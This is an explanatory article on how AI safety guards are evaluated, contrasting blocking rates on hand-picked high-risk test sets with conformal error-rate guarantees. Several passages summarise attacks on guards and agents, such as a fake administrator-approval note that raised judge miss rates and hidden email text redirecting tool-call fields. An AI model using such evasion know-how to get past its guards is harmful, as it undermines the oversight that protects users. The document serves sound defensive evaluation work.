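# Error-rate guarantees and blocking rates on hand-picked high-risk test cases

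## What a blocking rate is and how high-risk test cases are chosen

A guard is any component of an AI system that decides whether to allow or block a request, an output or an action. It may be a filter that checks each message before it reaches the model, or a second model that checks the answer. The model's own refusals also count as a guard if testers score them as blocks. Developers often test guards on a challenge set, a collection of cases that people chose because they are dangerous or hard. The main result is the blocking rate, which is the share of the harmful cases that the guard blocks.

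An error-rate guarantee is a proved upper bound on how often a guard will make errors on future cases. The proof assumes that future cases arise in the same way as the labelled cases used to set the guard's threshold, but hand-picked cases do not arise that way. A blocking rate of 97% on a challenge set is therefore not equivalent to a guaranteed miss rate of at most 3%.

### Scores, thresholds and four counts

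Most guards work by scoring text. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025), Kumar, Birur and colleagues, who work at a company with its own guard, describe the design behind the common commercial filters. The guard computes a risk score *s* for a text and blocks the text only if *s* is above a fixed threshold τ.

Lowering a guard's threshold makes it block more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, reports results for a fast scoring guard on WildJailbreak, a public test with 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, all in an adversarial style. At a threshold of 0.3, the guard caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. Lowering only the threshold, to 0.2, raised those rates to 95.5% and 16.2%. A blocking rate reported alone is therefore easy to inflate, since a guard that blocked every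 message would score 100%.

*CT0* also reports a slower guard, a generative model that judges each request, on the same 2,210 requests. Counting each flag as a block, the results fill a two-by-two table:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1,931 | 30 |
| Allowed | 69 | 180 |
| Total | 2,000 | 210 |

Four rates follow from it.

- The blocking rate is 1,931 / 2,000, or 96.55%. Many papers call it recall or the true positive rate.
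- The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the guard lets through: 69 / 2,000, or 3.45%. It always equals one minus the blocking rate.
- The false-block rate is the share of harmless cases that the guard blocks: 30 / 210, or 14.3%.
- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are harmful: 2,000 / 2,210, or about 90%.

*ConceptGuard* (2025) defines the blocking and false-block rates as the same fractions. It defines two corresponding rates for the model's own refusals, where evasive or irrelevant answers also count as blocks.

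The first three rates each use a single column of the table, so adding more harmless requests of the same kind would not change the blocking rate. Prevalence, the share of all requests that are harmful, affects what share of the blocked requests are harmful. In the table, 1,931 of 1,961 blocked requests are harmful. If the same rates held for 100,000 requests of which 10 were harmful, the guard would block nearly all of the 10 and more than 14,000 harmless requests. (This example is unfavorable to the guard, because the harmless requests in WildJailbreak are adversarial in style and most ordinary requests are not.) OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) draws a comparison with screening for rare diseases, where the same arithmetic applies. When a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick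 ones.

### Why random traffic is a poor source

The deployment distribution is the mix of cases, with their frequencies, that a system meets in real use. Dangerous cases are too scarce in it for random sampling to be the natural way to test a guard. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 1 in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thinking or intent. The figure for psychosis or mania is 0.07% when counted by weekly users instead of messages. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reported similarly low rates among user prompts sampled at OpenAI, with self-harm in 0.04% and hateful content with threats in 0.017%.

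At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 100,000 requests holds about 10 harmful ones, though the number will usually vary by chance between 4 and 17. Ten cases are too few to measure a good guard's miss rate, because a guard that misses 3% of harmful requests would still block all ten in about three samples out of four. To gather 400 harmful cases this way, testers would have to search about 4 million requests and have a reliable way to recognise each harmful one.

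Rarer failures are even harder to observe. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replay real ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model to forecast its behaviour. They note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about one in ten.

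### Where the cases come from instead

Testers therefore search for dangerous cases or create them. According to Williams and colleagues, test suites across the industry generally mix synthetic prompts, manually written prompts, and prompts from real use selected for difficulty, severity or adversarial intent.

Experts in mental health or in attacks can write cases from scratch. OpenAI produced targeted mental-health evaluations with a network of physicians and psychologists, who can recognize a crisis even when the person never names it. Kuamr and colleagues assembled a set of direct requests for harm, disguised requests and attempts to override the system's instructions, partly from published collections. They added very long prompts with the critical instructions hidden deep inside, because many guards process input only up to a length limit.

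High-risk test cases can also come from red-team transcripts, which record the requests people tried while deliberately attacking a system. These requests can be reused to test other guards. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) draws on 31 public red-team sources, with 183,660 distinct requests in all, to build data for probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activations. Its filters keep only requests of 15 to 400 characters, which would exclude the long prompts that Kuamr and colleagues wrote. Two good collections of attacks may therefore test a guard on quite different things.

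Language models can also write the cases. In 2022 Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write texts about self-harm from a template with random details, such as the narrator's age, the type of text and a word that had to appear. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* uses a more elaborate procedure, in which a Claude model writes a matched pair from each red-team request, one harmful and one harmless. The model is told to phrase the request as a real person would and never to state the crime outright. The pipeline rejects a pair if the harmful half contains a giveaway such as "hack" or "untraceable". Some words still appeared more often in one half than the other. In the finished set, pairs with "never" only in the harmful half outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless half by 13,896. For "own", the harmless half led by 14,815 pairs. A detector could score well on such data partly by relying on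 those words.

Logs of past failures supply test cases that came from real users. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluations consist of prompts from real use that previously led to misbehaviour. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI says it built its tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases its existing models were not yet handling ideally.

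Finally, a classifier can be used to search the logs. Markov and colleagues scored a large random sample of production data with their latest moderation model, then sent texts to human labellers: some at random, some because they scored high, and some because the model was most uncertain about them. They did this to collect training data, but the method works equally well for choosing test cases. About 40% of the texts selected this way were undesired in some category, against 3.4% under random selection. For hateful threats, the share rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, a factor of 22. However, a dangerous message that the classifier confidently scores low can be picked only at random.

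A classifier search has a statistical advantage over writing prompts by hand. If the testers choose messages at random within each band of scores and record the sampling rates, they know each message's inclusion probability, which is its chance of entering the test set. That probability is unknown for a prompt that a psychiatrist wrote.

### A blocking rate of 97% and three claims

Suppose testers run a guard on 400 hand-picked harmful requests. It blocks 388 and misses 12, so the blocking rate is 97% and the miss rate is 3%. The set contains no harmless requests, so the test cannot measure the false-block rate. People might use the 97% to support three claims: a description of these 400 cases, an estimate for harmful requests in deployment, or a guarantee about future requests. According to *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI evaluations, the evidence an evaluator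 needs depends on the claim. For example, evidence that a system solves olympiad mathematics problems does not by itself show that it can solve textbook linear algebra.

A blocking rate describes how a guard performed on a particular set of requests, for example that it blocked 388 of 400 at a given threshold. This description requires a fixed list of requests, a record of the guard's version and settings, and a stated rule for what counts as harmful and what counts as a block. It doesn't depend on how the testers found the requests. If the guard's verdict on the same request varies from run to run, repeated runs will give a precise estimate of the average.

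If the 400 test requests were a random sample of the harmful requests the guard meets in deployment, the testers could estimate that it blocks about 97% of them. Otherwise, they would need to know the inclusion probabilities, or the density ratio (how much more frequent each kind of request is in deployment than in the test set), and reweight the results. The mix of requests can matter a great deal. For example, if 200 of the test requests were blunt and 200 disguised, and all 12 misses were disguised requests, the guard missed 6% of the disguised ones. With that same test result, it would miss 0.3% of harmful requests in deployment if 5% of them were disguised, and 5.4% if 90% were.

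A third reading, between the description and the estimate and easy to confuse with either, applies the blocking rate to similar requests that could have been in the test set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of test items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. Margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy because they allow for the selection of the items from a larger population, according to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work. For the 400 requests, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 95% to 98%. The population behind that interval is the requests these testers might have picked on another day, so a larger challenge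 set would narrow the interval without making it any more representative of deployment.

The guarantee is that the guard's miss rate on future harmful requests will stay below a stated limit. It requires a calibration set, which is the set of labelled cases used to choose the threshold. These cases must be exchangeable with the future ones, meaning that the joint probability of all the cases is the same in any order. The limit must also include a margin for chance. Even if the 400 cases had been a true random sample, a guard with a real miss rate of 4.5% would miss 12 or fewer in about 9% of such tests, so the observed miss rate of 3% could not serve as the limit.

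### What challenge sets are good for

Some uses of a challenge set, such as finding failures, need no link to the deployment distribution. A missed request is a failure however the testers chose it, and they can read the 12 that got through one by one and trace each to a cause. When Markov and colleagues had people attack their moderation model before release, the attackers found that it gave high hate scores to texts containing a hash sign, probably because many of the hateful examples in its training data were short tweets. This was clearly a fault, even without an estimate of how often users type a hash sign.

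Blocking rates can also be used to compare guards, or versions of one guard. If all of them are tested on the same cases, the difference in their rates holds at least for those cases. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), three guards blocked between 97.5% and 98.6% of 1,100 high-risk medical queries, while OpenAI's moderation model blocked 46.0%, a gap far too wide to be due to noise.

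Hard test cases help in comparing versions of a model, since a test that every version passes cannot rank them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that recent models scored almost perfectly on a standard set of requests for disallowed content. The set no longer gave a useful signal of small changes, so OpenAI built a harder one to replace it. On another deliberately hard test, of more than 1,000 mental-health conversations, OpenAI found that its updated GPT-5 complied with its desired behaviour 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI warned that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic.

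A comparison on hard cases can still be a poor guide to what will change in use. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of disallowed content whose frequency in real traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one GPT-5-series model to the next. Scores on the Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, close to chance, while replaying a representative sample of conversations predicted it 92% of the time. A newer guard that beats the old one on the 400 requests may therefore not reduce the failures users see.

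Hand-picked cases may be the only practical test for rare and severe risks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, the replay method was limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages, and it recommends targeted tests for rare, severe risks. To find out whether a guard stops a request for help with a biological weapon, a developer has to write such a request or find an existing one. The result is informative about that request even if nobody knows how many similar ones will arrive.

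## How an error-rate guarantee is proved and why hand-picked cases fall outside it

Most error-rate guarantees for guards come from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that set a threshold from labelled calibration cases and prove a limit on future errors. The proofs apply even to an inaccurate guard. A guard whose scores were pure noise would still meet a 5% limit on missed harmful requests by blocking about 95% of all requests. However, the calibration cases must be exchangeable with the future ones. Independent random draws from one source meet this condition, and so do 401 requests drawn at random from a log without replacement, even though those draws are not independent.

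### The rank argument

Split conformal prediction is the simplest of these methods. It is called "split" because developers train the guard on one set of data and calibrate it on another. The proof starts with *n* harmful calibration requests, each given a risk score by the guard, and one more harmful request that will arrive in deployment.

1. Rank all *n* + 1 requests from the lowest score to the highest, assuming for now that no two scores are equal.
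2. Because the requests are exchangeable, the future request is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks. Its chance of taking a particular rank is 1/(*n* + 1).
3. Choose a whole number *k* and set the threshold just below the *k*-th lowest calibration score. The guard misses the future request only if it scores lower than that calibration request, which happens exactly when its rank among all *n* + 1 is *k* or less.
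4. The chance of a miss is therefore *k*/(*n* + 1). To keep it within a limit α, choose the largest *k* for which *k*/(*n* + 1) is at most α.

With 400 harmful requests and a limit of 5%, *k* is 20. The guard misses the 19 calibration requests with the lowest scores, and the chance that it misses the next harmful request is 20/401, or 4.99%. Tied scores can only reduce this chance, because the guard blocks every request that ties with the 20th lowest.

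The same argument works for filters on a model's output. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) describes Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, which deletes doubtful claims from a chatbot's answer. Each calibration answer gets a score equal to the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. The filter's threshold is the score at position ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉ in ascending order, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 400 answers and a 5% limit, that is position 381, or the 20th highest score, whereas the guard's threshold is counted from the lowest score.

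### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the argument from yes-or-no errors to any bounded loss that never grows as the system becomes stricter. For example, if a guard lets through 3 of the 10 harmful messages in a conversation, developers could count a loss of 0.3. Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026), in *ReCIRC*, set out the general rule. It selects the least strict threshold at which

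*n*/(*n* + 1) × (average calibration loss) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *B* is the largest possible loss. For single requests, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a block, so *B* is 1 and the rule becomes

(misses + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With *n* = 400 and α = 5%, the rule allows at most 19 misses, since (19 + 1)/401 is 4.99% and (20 + 1)/401 is 5.24%. The rank argument gave the same threshold. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the future request as a miss.

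The proof compares the developers' threshold with the least strict threshold at which the guard misses at most 5% of all 401 requests, including the future one. The developers could not compute this second threshold because they cannot see the future request. Their own threshold is always at least as strict, because they assume the worst about that request. Any future request that gets past the guard at the developers' threshold would therefore also get past it at the second threshold. At the second threshold, the guard misses at most 20 of the 401 requests, and by exchangeability the future request is equally likely to be any of the 401, so the chance that it is among the misses is at most 20/401.

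According to Marcondes e Resende and colleagues, the limit is also nearly tight, because under mild conditions the expected loss is at least α − 2*B*/(*n* + 1). For 400 requests, that means an expected miss rate of at least 4.5%, so the rule does not make the guard much stricter than it has to be.

### On average, or with high probability

Split conformal prediction and conformal risk control both limit the miss rate on average over calibration draws. Imagine that many teams each draw their own 400 harmful requests and set the threshold at 19 misses. Their guards' true miss rates would average 4.99%, but they would differ. About nine in ten would fall between 3.3% and 6.9%, and about 47% would be above 5%. A developer calibrates once and cannot tell which of these teams it resembles. (The limit is also an average over future requests, so, as Cherian and colleagues warn, results may be systematically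 worse on the most safety-critical ones.)

A guarantee that holds with high probability is stricter, because it requires at least 95% of the teams, say, to end up with a true miss rate below the limit. The standard tool is the binomial bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which applies when the developers fixed the guard's threshold before the test. If the guard has the same chance *r* of missing each of *n* independently drawn harmful requests, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The upper bound is the largest *r* that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing as few misses as the test found, or fewer. For 12 misses in 400 requests, an observed rate of 3%, the bound is about 4.8%, so the developers can claim with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is no higher than that.

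When the guard misses nothing, the calculation is short. A guard with miss rate *r* blocks all *n* requests with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 1%, this probability is 5.004% for 298 requests and 4.95% for 299. Developers therefore need 299 harmful requests without a miss before they can claim a miss rate under 1% at 95% confidence. The two kinds of guarantee ask for quite different amounts of data:

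| | On average over calibration draws | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmful cases for a 5% limit, with no misses | 19 | 59 |
| Fewest harmful cases for a 1% limit, with no misses | 99 | 299 |
| Misses allowed in 400 cases, 5% limit | 19 | 12 |
| Misses allowed in 400 cases, 1% limit | 3 | 0 |

A guard with a true miss rate of 3% meets a 5% limit but may still not be certified. Certification requires 12 or fewer misses in 400 cases, which this guard would achieve only about 58% of the time. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, call this probability the certificate's availability and compute it from the binomial formula before anyone collects the data. They study gates that release an output only when it seems reliable, and they measure the share of released outputs that are wrong, but the arithmetic is the same.

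In the main example, the limit is 10% and the true error rate is 5%. An 80% chance of certifying a single group of cases then requires 179 released examples. Certifying fifty groups at once requires 450 examples in each, because the allowed 5% chance of a false certificate is shared across all fifty. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit, the requirement rises to 13,407 per group.

The binomial bound needs a further step when developers use the same cases to choose the threshold. If they try many thresholds on the 400 requests and keep the one that looks best, its miss rate on those requests will be low partly by chance, and its bound will be too low. To address this with the Learn-then-Test method, developers list candidate thresholds and, for each one, test the hypothesis that the miss rate exceeds the limit. They may deploy only a threshold for which the test rejects that hypothesis.

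Because each test can wrongly pass an unsafe threshold, the developers also have to control the chance that any of them does. They can divide the 5% among the candidates, so that with ten thresholds each test gets 0.5%, which allows 9 misses in 400 instead of 12. Alternatively, they can order the thresholds beforehand from strictest to least strict, test each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can then pass only if the first unsafe one on the list passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Priye and colleagues use this version within each of their groups. According to Marcondes e Resende and colleagues, Learn-then-Test can also handle several settings at once and losses that sometimes grow as the system becomes stricter.

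### The step that uses random sampling

Each proof depends on random sampling at one step. In the rank argument, random sampling makes the future request equally likely to take any rank. In conformal risk control, it makes the future request equally likely to be any of the 401. In the binomial bound, it gives each test request the same chance *r* of getting through, where *r* is the guard's miss rate in deployment. Learn-then-Test uses the binomial step at every threshold. The other steps are counting and algebra, and they hold for any list of scores.

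Suppose now that testers wrote the 400 calibration requests themselves, and that all of them are blunt and score above 0.8. In deployment, one in three harmful requests is disguised and scores below 0.5, which ranks it below the whole calibration set. The chance that the next harmful request takes the lowest rank is then at least one in three, rather than the 1 in 401 derived in the proof. The calibration rule places the threshold above 0.8, so the guard misses at least a third of harmful requests despite a nominal limit of 5%, and the testers could not detect this from the calibration data.

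The error can also go the other way. If the testers collected only the harmful requests that are hardest to detect, ordinary harmful requests may score higher, and the guard may miss fewer than 5% of them while blocking more harmless requests than necessary. Many challenge sets are probably harder than real traffic, but showing this requires evidence about the requests in deployment.

The problem is easier to overlook with the binomial bound, because anyone can still enter 12 misses and 400 cases and get 4.8%. But if the guard always gives the same verdict on the same text, rerunning the test will produce 12 misses every time, so the interval can only describe variation in which requests were drawn. The proof assumes that the 400 requests were drawn at random from deployment, and *r* is the miss rate in the source of those draws. When a person chose the requests and nobody can say what the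 source was, *r* is undefined, and the 4.8% is an upper bound on the miss rate in an unspecified population.

When a guard's verdicts vary between runs, repeated runs give an interval only for its average verdict on these 400 requests, so they do not fill this gap.

### An imagined population of similar prompts

People often reply that a challenge set is a sample from the population of similar prompts that the testers might have written. Statisticians often reason this way about experiments whose participants were not a random sample, and the generalized accuracy of Keller and colleagues rests on the same idea. But the interval is correct only if several assumptions about how the testers worked are true.

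To define a population, the people who chose the test cases must have had a repeatable procedure, such as drawing at random from a list of harms and attack styles. "Similar prompts" is too vague to define one, since two people could disagree about whether a given prompt belongs to it.

The requests must also be independent draws, but hand-written requests rarely are, because a tester who finds a promising idea usually writes several versions of it. Suppose the 400 requests came from 100 ideas with four versions each, and the guard always gave the four versions the same verdict. The 12 misses are then 3 missed ideas out of 100, and the 95% upper bound is about 7.6% instead of 4.8%. In practice the four verdicts will agree only partly, so the correct bound will lie between these figures.

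The guard's verdicts must not influence which requests are selected for the test. If testers drop requests that the guard blocks easily, or keep rewriting one until it gets through, the number of misses depends partly on when they stopped, which the binomial formula doesn't account for.

Finally, the future cases must come from the same source, which is the hardest condition to meet. Even if the testers' procedure were perfectly random, the bound would cover only the next request produced by that procedure. Real attackers try attacks the testers did not think of and can adapt to the guard, and distressed users do not write the way physicians imagine they do. The reply can justify an interval only for requests from the testers' procedure, which are usually not the requests developers care about.

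These conditions are easy to miss when a method is advertised as free of assumptions. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, present a way to limit the worst outputs of a chatbot, such as the average toxicity in the upper tail. They write that it requires no assumptions about the model or the process that generates the data. Their theoretical setting nevertheless begins with *n* prompts sampled independently from one distribution, and they define the risk over "the population of prompts of interest". The freedom is real for the chatbot and for the automatic toxicity scorer, which may disagree with human raters to any degree. It does not extend to the choice of prompts. (Their main theorem is also asymptotic, so the stated confidence level holds only in the limit as the number of prompts grows.)

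The guarantee can apply to red-team requests if they are drawn at random from a finite list, such as the 183,660 requests behind *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. If developers drew 400 of these at random, the guarantee would hold for the next request drawn at random from the list. The population would then be explicit, and anyone could inspect it. The guarantee would not establish whether the list resembles the harmful requests in deployment.

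### Calibrating on harmful cases alone

In all the examples so far, the calibration set has contained only harmful requests. This gives a class-conditional guarantee, which limits the error rate within one class of cases. The guarantee requires the harmful calibration cases to be exchangeable with the harmful cases in deployment and places no condition on harmless ones.

This makes the guarantee independent of prevalence. If the share of harmful requests rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the guard will let through far more of them but miss the same fraction. Guarantees that mix the classes do depend on prevalence. Priye and colleagues, for example, certify precision, the share of released outputs that are correct. In one of their experiments, an old gate's precision fell to 75.3% when the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%.

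A class-conditional guarantee no longer holds if the mix of harmful cases changes, such as by shifting from blunt requests to disguised ones. If all 19 allowed misses fall among 200 disguised requests and none among 200 blunt ones, the estimated miss rate is 4.75% for an equal mix but 8.6%, well above the limit, when 90% of harmful requests are disguised.

Developers can extend the guarantee by calibrating a separate threshold for each kind of harmful request. With 200 disguised requests, a 5% limit allows 9 misses. If the limit holds for both disguised and blunt requests, it holds for every mixture of the two. Each kind requires additional data, and the amount grows in the way that Priye and colleagues calculate. A shift within a kind, such as from one style of disguise to another, can still break the guarantee, and an attack that matches none of the kinds has no guarantee.

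*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026), a theory of guards for AI agents, states the class condition explicitly. It considers agents that send emails, move money or edit files, and a gate that can block each action before it takes effect. Ray assumes that the policy-violating actions in the calibration set are exchangeable with the violating actions the agent will propose in deployment. He adds that exchangeability of the whole dataset, with violations and permitted actions pooled, is not enough. The requirement therefore applies to the harmful cases, which are the ones that testers most often write by hand.

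Ray then derives a limit for a whole run of the agent. If a run has *H* steps and the chance that any violation gets through should be at most δ, the gate's miss rate at each step must be at most δ/*H*. The proof adds up the risk over the steps and sets the unknown chance that the agent attempts a violation at each step to 1, its largest possible value, so the limit doesn't depend on how common violations are. This limit can be strict. For a run of ten steps and an overall limit of 5%, the limit per step is 0.5%, which allows only one miss among 400 violating calibration actions. Calibrating on complete runs avoids the division by *H* but requires those runs to be exchangeable with the ones in deployment.

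### What recent papers count as outside the guarantee

Even if calibration cases are sampled at random, the guarantee can fail when deployment conditions later change. Ray counts it as a breach of exchangeability when an attacker alters the text that the gate's judge reads, and he adds a term to the limit for the extra misses this can cause. He tested one such alteration, a 16-token note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. To keep the limit valid, developers would need to prove a maximum for that increase across all possible alterations, and testing one note shows only that the maximum is at least as large as the increase measured.

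A guard can change which actions an agent attempts, because the agent may try something else when an action is blocked. Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a gate based on a 7-billion-parameter model. An attack succeeded only without the gate in 29 tasks and only with it in 22. Even a random sample of actions logged before a guard was added may therefore not be exchangeable with the actions it will check.

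Ray's calibration experiment resembles the situation of a developer with a hand-picked set. He scored 23 judges on AgentDojo, a public test for agents, using 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attack goals. He split these items in half at random 500 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. With a limit of 5%, every judge blocked everything. Half of 35 is at most 18, so even with no misses the formula gives (0 + 1)/(18 + 1), or 5.3%, which is above the limit. With a limit of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attack goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. With a limit of 20%, it missed 13.8%, but Ray does not treat that result as certified because its upper bound was 26.4%.

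He notes that the random splits measure how the method behaves with limited data and do not test exchangeability with deployment. Randomly splitting a set of cases makes the two halves exchangeable with each other, however the cases were chosen. A guard calibrated on one half of a challenge set will therefore, on average, stay within the limit on the other half. This result confirms that the developers applied the method correctly, but it would be the same even if no real attack resembled any of the cases.

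Priye and colleagues, writing in September 2026, state that their formal guarantees apply only to the distribution from which the certification cases were drawn. Developers must fix that distribution before drawing the sample, along with the scores, the groups and the order of the thresholds. Priye and colleagues treat even the official test set of CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, as a shifted deployment, because 18.2% of it is out of scope, compared with 6.25% of the pool they use for evaluation. They also distinguish a change in the shares of the labels, which reweighting can correct with some trade-off, from a change in the correct outcomes for the same inputs. Reweighting by input features cannot correct the second kind of change, since the inputs look the same as before.

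*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, June 2026) presents a certificate for systems that answer some inputs and abstain on others. The certificate assumes independent draws from one distribution and a minimum sample size that depends on the settings. Two of the paper's image datasets fell short of that size. ADE20K supplied 1,500 calibration images when about 2,712 were required, and a test on ImageNet-V2, which also involved a shift to new images, used 25,000 when about 32,000 were required. Yu and Liu report these results as "descriptive stress tests" and do not count them as evidence that the certificate is valid.

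They keep to this even for ImageNet-V2, where none of the ten runs broke a limit. By the binomial bound, zero failures in ten runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 25.9%. Neither ImageNet-V2 nor ADE20K is a hand-picked set of dangerous requests, and more images could fix the shortfall on ADE20K. A blocking rate on a challenge set belongs under the same label for a more basic reason. The requests were not drawn at random, and adding more hand-picked requests would not change that.

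## What a guarantee for all traffic implies for a high-risk subset or for shifted cases

Even a valid guarantee calibrated on cases drawn at random from deployment limits only the average error rate. That average can be 1% while the rate is much higher on a small, dangerous part of the traffic, such as the requests that a challenge set targets. The guarantee also no longer holds if the traffic, the prompt or the underlying model changes, although some thresholds still work afterwards.

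### The α/*p* bound

Let *p* be the share of traffic that belongs to some subset, and let α be the limit on the overall error rate. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates inside and outside the subset:

*p* × (error rate inside) + (1 − *p*) × (error rate outside) ≤ α.

The second term cannot be negative, so the first term alone is at most α. Dividing by *p* gives

error rate inside ≤ α/*p*.

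The two sides are equal when every error falls inside the subset and the guard's overall error rate equals the limit, so the overall limit alone cannot give a tighter bound.

With α = 1%, the error rate can be as high as 10% on a subset that makes up 10% of traffic, and as high as 50% on one that makes up 2%. The guarantee doesn't limit the error rate on a subset of 1% or less, because the guard could fail on every case in it and still meet the 1% target. If the subset is 0.5% of traffic, failing on all of it uses only half of the allowed errors.

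Harmful requests are themselves a small subset of traffic. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a guard that allowed everything would make an error on only 0.01% of requests, far below a 1% limit. Developers avoid this problem by calibrating on harmful requests alone, but a guard could still meet a 1% limit on the miss rate while missing every attack of a kind that makes up 1% of harmful requests, as long as it caught all the others.

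*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies the bound to AI agents that act through tool calls, which are structured commands with several fields, such as the amount and the account in a payment. Text hidden in an email that the agent reads may change either field against the user's wishes, and a guard has to catch the change. In the paper's tests, about 12% of all fields were target fields, which determine where an action goes, such as a recipient or an account. A 1% limit across all fields can therefore permit violations in about 8% of target fields.

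This concentration also appeared in the paper's experiments. On InjecAgent, a public test of attacks on agents, a guard with an overall limit of 10% had a violation rate of 2.9% across all fields but let through every attacked target field.

Developers could compensate by tightening the overall limit. To hold target fields to 1%, they would have to set it at α × *p*, or 0.12%. By the calibration rule, 10,000 calibration fields would then allow 11 violations. Calibrating on only the 1,200 target fields among them, with a 1% limit, also allows 11. But under the overall limit, violations in every other field count towards the 11 as well, so the guard has to be strict about email bodies to protect account numbers. Rahman and colleagues prove that developers cannot avoid this extra strictness if they calibrate the guard only on overall losses, because those losses can be identical whether all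 the violations fall on target fields or all fall on email bodies.

Rahman and colleagues' limit for target fields covers attacked and unattacked fields together. This matters little in the benchmarks, where roughly 85% to 94% of the fields are under attack. But in a deployment where attacks reach one target field in 1,000, a guard could let every attack through and still meet a 1% limit. They therefore also describe a limit for attacked fields alone.

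### Why no guarantee covers every individual input

The smallest possible subset is a single input, and for most texts *p* is then close to zero. Marcondes e Resende and colleagues note that no method can limit the error rate on each input separately from a finite sample, without assumptions about the data, unless it is allowed to give trivial answers. They credit the result to Vovk (2012), Lei and Wasserman (2014), and Barber and colleagues (2021). In conformal prediction, a trivial answer is a set of possible outcomes that excludes almost nothing. The equivalent for a guard is to block almost everything.

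If a guarantee limits the miss rate to 5% for each harmful text, the guard ends up blocking about 95% of harmless requests, like a guard whose scores are pure noise. Some texts are so rare that the calibration set almost certainly does not contain them. In two worlds that differ only in whether one such text is harmful, the calibration data will look the same, so the guard will treat the text the same way. Since it must block the text at least 95% of the time in the world where the text is harmful, it must also do so in the world where the text is harmless. The same argument works for every rare text.

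The argument depends on treating each text as unrelated to all others. Developers can do better if they assume that similar texts carry similar risks, but the result then depends on how well that assumption holds. Marcondes e Resende and colleagues propose ReCIRC, which uses separate labelled data to estimate each input's risk and gives riskier inputs a stricter threshold. They tested it on outlining polyps in colonoscopy images, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. With one threshold for all images, the missed share rose sharply on difficult ones, while ReCIRC kept it near the limit. The proved guarantee still covers only the average over all images, and the improvement on difficult ones depends on the accuracy of the risk estimates.

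### Guarantees for groups fixed in advance

A practical compromise is to define the groups before looking at the calibration results and calibrate a separate threshold for each, as in the earlier example of blunt and disguised requests. Each group's error-rate limit then holds however the mix of groups changes.

The main difficulty with setting a limit for each group is getting enough data. Each group needs at least 99 harmful cases for a 1% limit that holds on average over calibration draws. If one kind of attack makes up 0.5% of harmful requests, it takes a random sample of about 19,800 harmful requests to get 99 of that kind. If 1 in 10,000 messages is harmful, that means searching about 198 million messages. Developers who want 95% confidence in all the limits at once need even more data. With 20 groups and a 1% limit, each group needs 597 cases without a miss, compared with 299 for a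 single group.

Rahman and colleagues met this constraint when they calibrated separately for each role a field can play. They had 145 to 531 target fields per model, enough for a 1% limit, but at most 22 fields that hold credentials, such as passwords. Even with no violations, 22 cases cannot support a limit below 1/23, or 4.3%. Their method pools such rare roles with other high-risk ones. The guarantee then covers the pool as a whole, and the α/*p* bound applies again to credentials within it.

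Separate thresholds can also cost usefulness. With a 1% limit for target fields, the role-specific guard kept violations between 0.0% and 0.3% across six models, while alternatives with a single threshold reached as much as 21.2%. However, its utility, a measure of how much legitimate work the guard leaves intact, was only 9.4% to 14.9%, compared with up to 43.0% for the alternatives. (These figures come from a score that reads the attacker's own text, which a deployed guard could not do.)

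A guard that uses separate thresholds must also identify which group each new case belongs to. This is easy for a tool call, because its fields are named, but harder for a disguised request, which has no label. Developers can instead apply the strictest group's threshold to every case. Every group's limit then still holds, but the guard blocks more harmless requests.

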